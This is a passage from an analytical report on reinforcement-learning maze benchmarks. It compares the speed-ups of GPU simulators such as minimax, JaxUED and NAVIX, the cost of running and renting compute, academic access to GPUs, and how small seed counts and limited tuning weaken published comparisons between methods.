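| Mazes running at once | 1 | 32 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, steps a second | 2,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| minimax, steps a second | 3,000 | 76,000 | 582,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Speed-up (before rounding) | 1.6 | 6.5 | 37 | 136 |

The new version is hardly faster with a single maze, because one small maze uses little of a GPU's capacity. Almost all of the speedup comes from running many mazes at once.

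With 32 mazes, the usual number in training, the simulator is 6.5 times faster, but training on random mazes became 20 times faster. Most of the gain must therefore come from compiling the whole training loop.

### From days to hours

The table gives the time for 30,000 PPO updates on one V100, averaged over ten runs. The last column is for agents that use S5, a newer memory network, instead of the LSTM. The two parallel methods are new versions of Robust PLR and ACCEL, and their speed-ups are relative to the originals in dcd.

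| Method | dcd, hours | minimax, hours | Speed-up | Speed-up with S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mazes | 63 | 3 | 20 | 28 |
| Robust PLR | 119 | 5 | 26 | 27 |
| ACCEL | 104 | 4 | 24 | 25 |
| PAIRED | 426 | 7 | 62 | 125 |
| Parallel PLR | – | 3 | 36 | 47 |
| Parallel ACCEL | – | 3 | 32 | 40 |

Running the first four methods with ten seeds each takes about 190 GPU-hours in minimax, compared with 7,120 in dcd. On a single V100, that is eight days instead of 297.

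Jiang and colleagues report speed-ups of "over 120×" for minimax, but only one entry in their table is that high. That entry is for PAIRED, and it combines the new software with a switch from an LSTM to an S5 network. During learning, an LSTM has to work through an episode one step at a time, while S5 can process many steps together, so part of the speed-up comes from the network rather than from the simulator and the compiled loop. With an LSTM, PAIRED's speed-up is 62×. Jiang and colleagues also found that results with S5 were more sensitive to the learning rate and other settings, and varied more between runs.

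JaxUED is faster still. Coward and colleagues report 1.0 to 1.7 hours per run on an Nvidia A40, including regular tests of the agent during training. They call this roughly 100 times faster than dcd, but note that the comparison is not entirely fair because the hardware differs. The speed-up is 42 times for random mazes and 119 times for Robust PLR, but dcd's Robust PLR run contained about twice as many environment steps, so the speed-up per step there is about 60 times.

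A newer GPU explains only a small part of the improvement. Cho and colleagues ran the old dcd code on an A100, a more powerful card than the V100. Their runs on random mazes took 12.4 hours for 82 million steps, or about 1,800 steps a second. In the earlier tests on a V100, dcd managed about 1,100. JaxUED manages about 45,000 on an A40. (Cho and colleagues ran 16 mazes at once instead of 32, which probably held dcd back somewhat.)

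Learning now takes up most of a run. In JaxUED, PLR and Robust PLR play the same number of rounds, but PLR learns from all of them and Robust PLR from only about half. PLR takes 1.5 hours and Robust PLR takes 1.0, so about half of PLR's updates account for the half-hour difference. All of its updates would then take about an hour, or two-thirds of its total time. The same calculation for minimax, using random mazes and Robust PLR, gives a little over half. A faster simulator could therefore save only a modest part of the remaining time, unless researchers also sped up PPO.

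### Playing new and stored levels together

Robust PLR needs about 60,000 rounds to make 30,000 updates, because the agent doesn't learn in the rounds that try out new levels. The parallel versions in minimax put both kinds of round into one larger batch:

- Parallel PLR plays 64 mazes at once. Half are new and half come from the store.
- Parallel ACCEL plays 96. A third are new, a third come from the store, and the rest are edited copies of those stored levels.

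The program scores the whole batch, and the agent learns from the stored mazes. Every round now includes an update, so 30,000 rounds are enough. A GPU with spare capacity can run the extra mazes in little additional time. Parallel PLR ran 38% faster than Robust PLR, and Parallel ACCEL ran 33% faster than ACCEL. Both are about as fast as training on random mazes. Their scores on the test mazes were slightly lower than the originals' with an LSTM and slightly higher with S5, so there is no clear loss of quality.

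The saving is only in hours. Parallel PLR and Robust PLR both use 492 million environment steps for 30,000 updates. Parallel ACCEL uses about 737 million, compared with 553 million for ordinary ACCEL, because ACCEL tries new levels less often when it alternates between tasks instead of doing them in parallel. Parallel ACCEL would therefore do better than ordinary ACCEL in a comparison of GPU-hours but worse in a comparison of steps.

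minimax can also divide a batch between several GPUs. If they shared one store of levels, they would have to stop and exchange results whenever the store changed. Each GPU therefore keeps its own, so two GPUs would hold 2,000 levels each instead of sharing 4,000. Agents trained this way did about as well on the test mazes.

### Larger batches

When the mazes run on the GPU, a much larger batch takes only slightly longer to simulate. At the speeds in the table above, a 256-step round takes about 0.11 seconds with 32 mazes and about 0.13 seconds with 1,024, which produce 32 times as much experience.

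That made it practical for Jiang and colleagues to train agents on up to 2,048 mazes at once, which raised the agents' scores on the test mazes. Averaging over more mazes probably helps by making each PPO update less noisy. If the mazes are independent, the random error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so using 64 times as many mazes cuts it to an eighth.

But an update with an eighth of the error doesn't improve the agent as much as 64 ordinary updates, so larger batches use experience less efficiently. Suppose an agent needs 10,000 updates to reach some solved rate with 32 mazes and only 1,000 with 2,048. It uses 82 million steps in the first case and 524 million in the second, over six times as many. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the experiments with minimax.

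This is a good trade when simulating a step takes almost no time. Simulating the 15.7 billion steps of a full run with 2,048 mazes would take more than 11 days in MiniGrid at its top speed, and a little over two hours in minimax's maze. But training PPO on that data takes much longer than simulating it.

A new method tested with a large batch could also beat an older one's published score just because of the batch size.

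### How researchers used the saving

Some groups kept the old budget, while others trained for far longer. The table shows four studies.

| Study | Software | Steps per run | GPU | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coward and colleagues | JaxUED | 246 million | A40 | 1.0–1.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues | JaxUED | 246 million | RTX 5090 | not given |
| Mead and colleagues | based on JaxUED and SFL's code | 3.9 billion | A40 | 5.7–25.8 |
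| Cho and colleagues | dcd | 41–185 million | A100 | 5.8–31.8 |

The figure of 3.9 billion steps comes from the settings that Mead and colleagues used to test DEGen:

30,000 updates × 512 steps × 256 parallel mazes = 3,932,160,000 steps.

This is 16 times the older budget. One run on random mazes would have taken 42 days at dcd's speed and now takes 11.3 hours. That is only 7.5 times as long as the 246-million-step run that Coward and colleagues timed on the same model of GPU, probably because running 256 mazes at once uses the GPU more fully than running 32.

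The longer runs offset much of the computation saved by faster simulators. Mead and colleagues compared ten combinations of method and score on the ordinary mazes, with eight seeds each. Based on their average run times, this comparison took about 800 A40-hours, about four times the 190 V100-hours for the smaller comparison in minimax.

The methods' run times also show that steps without learning now take very little time on a GPU. ACCEL takes 5.7 hours and PLR 6.9, compared with 11.3 for random mazes, presumably because ACCEL and PLR agents don't learn in every round. SFL takes 10.9 hours, although its settings imply at least 15 billion extra steps for choosing levels. SFL and random mazes ran on different code, so the comparison between them is only rough.

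DEGen is the slowest at 25.8 hours, because the agent has to wait while the designer fills in new squares one at a time. A GPU can run many mazes side by side, but the steps within each maze must run in order, so extra steps still add time. Mead and colleagues say that replay methods may be the better choice in small mazes if they reach similar scores.

Yuan and colleagues kept to 246 million steps for PACE and ran each maze experiment on a single RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. They give no run times, but JaxUED's speed on an A40 suggests each run took hours rather than days. They may have used more of the saved computing time for tuning. Running each of the 210 combinations in their grid of replay settings once would take about 13 days on an A40 at JaxUED's speed for random mazes, compared with 551 days on a V100 with dcd.

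### Is it really 200,000 times faster?

minimax and JaxUED include only the maze task. NAVIX rewrites many of MiniGrid's other worlds in JAX as well, including rooms with keys, doors and lava. XLand-MiniGrid, another JAX library, has a different aim. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, it offers rules that researchers can combine into many new grid worlds for studying agents that learn how to learn.

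Pignatelli and colleagues claim a speed-up of more than 200,000 for NAVIX, which is far above anything in the minimax or JaxUED results. Their paper contains several quite different measurements:

- With 8 worlds running at once and no training, NAVIX was about 45 times faster than MiniGrid on average.
- In an empty room, again without training, NAVIX ran about 2 million copies at once and usually completed 1,000 steps in each within a second. MiniGrid managed 16 copies in about the same time. The ratio is about 130,000.
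- NAVIX trained 2,048 PPO agents at once in an empty room, for a million steps each, in 49 seconds. MiniGrid took 318 seconds to train one.

The claimed 200,000-fold speed-up comes from the training test and contains an error. The paper divides 2,048 × 1 million steps by 49 seconds and reports about 670 million steps a second, but the correct answer is 41.8 million. The reported figure is 16 times too high, and each agent trained in 16 copies of the room, so the paper probably counted those copies separately for NAVIX but not for MiniGrid. Counting both the same way gives a speed-up of about 13,000.

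Even the figure of 13,000 measures total output, and only a researcher who wants 2,048 small agents would benefit from all of it. That could help with a large search over settings or with running many seeds. It is a poor guide to how long it takes to train one agent with memory on the maze benchmark, where learning already takes up most of the run. The speed-up of 45 with 8 worlds is closer to everyday use, but it excludes the time spent learning.

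### What a rewrite can change

Only environments written for these chips get the full benefit. To use a new environment with minimax, a researcher has to write it in JAX, according to the library's page on PyPI. ACCEL also needs a function that edits levels, and PAIRED needs a second environment in which the designer can build them. This work is manageable for a grid of walls, but much harder for a task such as MazeExplorer, which runs on Doom's game engine. Faster simulators don't speed up training on a physical robot, which can't run faster than real time.

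Researchers therefore have a reason to choose tasks that already exist in JAX. When Yuan and colleagues wanted a harder test than mazes, they used Craftax, a JAX version of the older game Crafter. They could train each agent for about a billion steps on a single A100. Evidence of how well a method performs outside mazes may increasingly depend on which other games someone has rewritten in JAX.

Rewriting a simulator can also change the task, sometimes on purpose. NAVIX gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, however long the agent takes. Pignatelli and colleagues made this change because they object that MiniGrid's reward depends on the number of steps taken as well as the current state and action. An agent that arrives on step 240 of 250 gets 1 in NAVIX and about 0.14 in MiniGrid. The two simulators can therefore be compared on solved rate but not on average reward, and agents trained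 on the two rewards may behave differently.

Unintended changes are harder to notice. Jiang and colleagues thank two outside researchers for finding "important bugs" in the first release of minimax. They report solved rates of 0.82 for Robust PLR and 0.83 for ACCEL, whereas Coward and colleagues quote minimax's scores for the same methods as 0.70 and 0.73. Both papers give the same scores for random mazes and PAIRED. Neither group explains the difference, but corrected code and new runs could account for it. The higher score increases Robust PLR's lead over random mazes in minimax from 0.15 to 0.27, so the apparent benefit of replay depends on which figures are used.

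Errors in the maze code should be fairly easy to find. Movement is deterministic, so a program can play the same actions on the same levels in MiniGrid and in the new version, then check that every observation and reward matches. The training code is harder to check this way. Two libraries will normally draw different random numbers, so their agents see different mazes and learn differently even if both programs are correct. Researchers can then compare only average results, and with ten seeds they could easily mistake the effect of a small error for chance variation.

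## Which laboratories can check the results?

Any laboratory with one modern GPU can now repeat the standard maze experiments. Before 2023, a full comparison of methods would have occupied a typical university researcher's GPUs for months. Not every laboratory can yet repeat experiments in environments more complex than the maze.

### What university groups have

In their report on minimax, Jiang and colleagues call the computing requirement a "major obstacle" to progress in the field, and "especially taxing for more GPU-poor academic labs". They were introducing a faster library, so they had a reason to stress how slow the old one was. They measured its speed carefully but give no figures for the hardware that academic groups own.

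*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. On four GPUs, comparing four methods with ten seeds each took 74 days (7,120 GPU-hours) with the old software and takes two days with minimax.

The complaint was therefore fair for full comparisons but less fair for single experiments, since one run on random mazes took under three days on one GPU. PAIRED was the exception, because each run took almost 18 days and few respondents could have kept a GPU that long without interruption.

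Khandelwal and colleagues recruited people by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so frustrated researchers may have been more likely to answer. But other sources give similar numbers. Of the language researchers surveyed in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% had access to fewer than eight GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that the projects behind accepted papers on large general-purpose models typically used four GPUs. Neither source covers reinforcement learning specifically.

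Laboratories' access to GPUs varies widely around the typical figures. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents, a professor at an American liberal arts college, had only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090 gaming cards. Another expected Swiss universities to share 10,000 of the newest data-centre GPUs. Researchers who share a cluster may also have to queue, and one respondent reported waits of up to two or three days. According to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025), Australian universities still run V100s, the model used for the older maze timings, and have on average about one GPU for every three active users.

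Companies have more computing power than universities. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. Teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did, and about 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team. Besiroglu and colleagues worry that universities will scrutinise influential models less as a result.

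However, when CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, it found few differences between academia and industry in their use of computing or their concerns about it. More respondents named talent than computing as a limit on the projects they chose. The survey can be consistent with the earlier evidence, because researchers who plan projects around the hardware they have may not feel short of it, and wouldn't report abandoning a 74-day experiment they had never considered.

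### What a comparison costs to rent

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives a median on-demand price of $0.99 an hour for a V100 in November 2026. The cloud company Runpod lists the newer A40, which Oxford researchers used for JaxUED and DEGen, at $0.44 an hour. The table applies these prices to four sets of experiments.

| Experiments | GPU-hours | Cost at current prices |
|---|---|---|
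| dcd, four methods, ten seeds | 7,120 (V100) | $7,050 |
| minimax, same methods and seeds | 190 (V100) | $190 |
| JaxUED, five methods, ten seeds | 67 (A40) | $29 |
| DEGen and nine alternatives, eight seeds | about 800 (A40) | $350 |

(The JaxUED experiments are cheaper partly because they matched environment steps, while those in the first two rows matched PPO updates.)

Prices vary widely between providers. Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists the V100 at $2.48 an hour, which would raise the cost of the dcd comparison to about $17,700 and that of the minimax comparison to $470. Sarı's median hourly price for a set of older GPUs that includes the V100 fell from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, so a laboratory that rented GPUs for the dcd comparison in 2023 would probably have paid more than $7,050.

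Tuning used to cost even more than the final runs. A single run of each of the 210 combinations of settings in the PACE paper's search would cost about $13,100 with dcd on random mazes and about $140 with JaxUED. These figures exclude failed runs, debugging and a researcher's time.

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics and found that 85% had no budget for cloud computing, so even a small bill can be awkward. Most relied on machines their institutions owned, and what matters to them is how long they wait for a shared GPU. But almost any research group can afford $29, so rental cost can no longer explain why nobody has checked a standard maze result.

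### Who ran the experiments

The early maze papers came from universities working with large technology companies. Dennis and colleagues, who started the benchmark in 2020, were at Berkeley and Google. The table lists some of the main work since then.

| Work | Year | Researchers' institutions | GPU for the mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 2021 | University College London, Facebook (now Meta), Berkeley, Oxford | V100 |
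| minimax | 2023 | Meta, University College London, Berkeley | V100 |
| JaxUED | 2024 | Oxford | A40 |
| DEGen | 2026 | Oxford | A40 |
| PACE | 2026 | National University of Defense Technology and Xiamen University, China | RTX 5090 |

The change after 2023 fits the idea that faster software allowed more laboratories to do this research, although five papers are too few to prove it. Companies may also have lost interest in small mazes.

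Jiang writes in his thesis that his joint position at Meta "largely enabled" the questions he pursued. He thanks the company for collaborators and ideas and doesn't mention GPUs there, but the main maze results of his 2021 paper alone took 18,300 V100-hours, or about $18,100 at Sarı's price. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, describes internships and joint projects as a common way for academics to get access to company clusters. These arrangements don't help an outsider who wants to check the work.

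### Who re-ran the older methods?

Researchers have re-run the methods that need little computation several times, but have re-run PAIRED, which needs a lot, less often. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues trained PAIRED themselves for 250 million steps, but took its score after 3 billion steps from the original paper. The ACCEL paper then reused the 2021 scores.

Coward and colleagues re-ran every method they compared in 2024, including PAIRED, and printed scores from older libraries, labelled "reported", beside their own. If they had only copied the old scores instead, readers could not have seen how well training on random mazes works, or that earlier papers had trained some methods for more steps.

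Mead and colleagues also retrained PAIRED for their DEGen paper, at about 23.5 hours per run. Yuan and colleagues left PAIRED out of the PACE comparison because it trains additional policies and so uses computation differently. Cost was hardly an obstacle by then, since ten PAIRED runs in JaxUED take about 17 A40-hours, which costs $7.50.

Few of these checks were fully independent. Jakob Foerster of Oxford is a co-author of the papers on Robust PLR, ACCEL, JaxUED and DEGen, and Coward and colleagues thank Jiang and say that dcd and minimax heavily inspired their code. Checks with shared authors can still be useful. The JaxUED result is, if anything, more credible because it weakened a claim in earlier papers that Foerster had helped to write. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues, who developed TRACED, have authors in common with that group. But Yuan's team used JaxUED and Cho's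 used dcd, so an error in either library could affect their results as well. A separate group could run a stronger test by writing the maze, PPO and the level store from the published descriptions alone.

### How scarce computing weakens the evidence

When runs take a lot of computation, researchers cut the number of seeds first. In the paper that introduced rliable, Agarwal and colleagues warn that as benchmarks became more demanding, researchers began evaluating only a few runs per task, which makes average scores unreliable.

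The next table applies this to a comparison between random mazes and Robust PLR. It assumes that an agent's average solved rate has a standard deviation of 0.08 across seeds, about the level in JaxUED. The second column gives the true lead that a study would detect four times out of five at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Seeds per method | Detectable lead | Cost with dcd | Cost with JaxUED |
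|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | $540 | $3 |
| 5 | 0.16 | $900 | $6 |
| 10 | 0.11 | $1,800 | $11 |
| 40 | 0.05 | $7,200 | $44 |

Small studies can also exaggerate one method's lead over another. With five seeds per method, a lead has to reach about 0.12 to be significant. If the true lead is 0.05, any study that finds a significant lead will report more than double the true value. When researchers publish mainly their significant results, many published leads shrink in later studies.

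At dcd's speed, running 40 seeds was impractical for most groups. It is now affordable, yet Yuan and colleagues used ten seeds and Mead and colleagues used eight. DEGen's lead of 0.04 over the next-best method, PLR with the MNA score, is too small to confirm with eight seeds. Judging by the variation in the paper, about 50 seeds per method would be enough. The extra runs would take around 1,400 A40-hours and cost about $600. Mead and colleagues instead gave each agent 16 times the usual experience, which is reasonable for finding out how good the agents can get but a poor way to separate two close methods.

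Limited computation also restricts tuning. When Jiang developed PLR, he compared settings mainly on Procgen because runs on his MiniGrid tasks, which had several rooms and were not the standard maze, took much longer. He then reported three or four runs on the MiniGrid tasks, against ten on Procgen's easy difficulty. For the hard difficulty, he reused the settings from the easy one to save computation. His code also couldn't spread training over several GPUs, so he used smaller batches than earlier papers, and he warns that his baseline scores are not directly comparable with theirs.

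In the 2021 maze experiments, Jiang tuned PLR and reused most of the resulting settings for Robust PLR and REPAIRED, the paper's new methods. This probably put the new methods at a disadvantage. The more common danger is that researchers tune a new method thoroughly but take the baselines' settings from old papers. Readers may then credit the new idea with an improvement that came from the tuning.

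The third loss is the ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to see whether that part matters. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example from computer vision. Researchers first credited the success of CLIP, a model that links images and text, largely to its training objective. Controlled experiments three years later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought.

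A similar open question in maze research is how much the random-maze baseline gained in JaxUED from letting agents finish interrupted episodes. Ten runs with that change and ten without would take about 30 GPU-hours on an A40 and cost about $13.

Several of these gaps have remained even though computing has become cheaper, so cost can't be the whole explanation. A graduate student has little to gain from running someone else's method on 40 more seeds, and journals and conferences usually prefer new methods to repeated experiments. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, Allen and Taufer (2026) argue that researchers are short of time as well as money, especially those with heavy teaching loads and little administrative support. Checking a maze result now takes perhaps a day of computing and several weeks of skilled work.

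### Richer environments

Computing costs matter more in the environments that researchers use to show that a method works outside mazes. Yuan and colleagues' Craftax comparison took 50 runs of a billion steps each (ten seeds for each of five methods) on an A100 with 80 GB of memory. At Sarı's median price of $1.94 an hour for an A100, the comparison costs $97 for every hour that each run takes.

Craftax is public, so hardware is the only obstacle to repeating its experiments. An A100 cost $19,000 to buy when Khandelwal and colleagues checked prices in 2024, compared with $1,300 for an RTX 3090. But the A100 was one of the most common cards among their respondents, so many university groups could repeat the experiments, if slowly. The liberal arts professor with the desktop computer probably couldn't, at least without smaller batches.

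DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a 3D world called XLand to train agents on an enormous range of games, and published results from it in 2021 and 2023. It has not released the environment, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments however many GPUs they have. This matters for maze research because Jiang and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as part of their evidence that choosing training levels automatically produces more robust agents, and readers have to take that paper's results on trust.

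XLand-MiniGrid is an open alternative to XLand that applies the same idea of combinable rules to small grids. Researchers can use it to test whether a training method still works when the rules and goals vary, which the standard maze can't show. It isn't suitable for verifying DeepMind's scores, because an agent in a small grid doesn't face the same problems of vision, movement and physics. If a method succeeds in XLand and fails in XLand-MiniGrid, the cause could be the method, the environment or the amount of training.

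### Ways to make checking easier

Releasing trained agents probably allows the most checking for the least effort. The maze agent in Jiang's thesis has roughly half a million weights, so its file would be about two megabytes. With the files for every seed, anyone could put the agents in mazes with loops, give them a second object to choose or search for the levels where they do worst, without training anything. Several of the open questions about what maze agents have learned could be studied with these files alone. But nobody can tell from trained agents whether the researchers tuned the baselines fairly or left out failed runs. Checking that requires the training code, the settings and new seeds.

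Setting the same limit on environment steps for every method, as in the JaxUED experiments, stops researchers from winning simply by training longer, and a low limit lets small groups compete. But larger batches produce better agents, so the best method on a small budget may not be the best on a large one. A limit on steps also doesn't count the computation used to tune a method or to run a designer that is slow but uses few steps. A second limit, in hours on a named GPU, would cover the designer.

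Researchers could report the GPU-hours for everything they ran, including tuning and abandoned experiments, with separate figures for the new method and each baseline. This would take almost no work, and readers could see if one method had 200 trial runs and another had none. But voluntary reporting spreads slowly. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that only 57% of language-processing papers in 2025 named the GPU model they used, up from about 30% in 2020.

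In the United States, the ACCESS programme gives researchers time on national machines and approves small requests quickly. The minimax comparison, at 190 GPU-hours, appears to be small enough to qualify. However, Allen and Taufer report that about 71% of the users of these national resources from 2014 to 2023 worked at the most research-intensive universities. ACCESS's current funding award ends in 2027, and the operating details of a planned national AI resource are not yet settled.

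If a test needs little computation, more groups can run it with enough seeds to tell whether small differences are real. The maze test is already small enough for this, but because rankings change from task to task, several small tests would be more useful than one. A group with four GPUs could run ordinary mazes, key mazes, Sokoban and a few XLand-MiniGrid tasks with 40 seeds each, provided it kept to the older training length of about 246 million steps.
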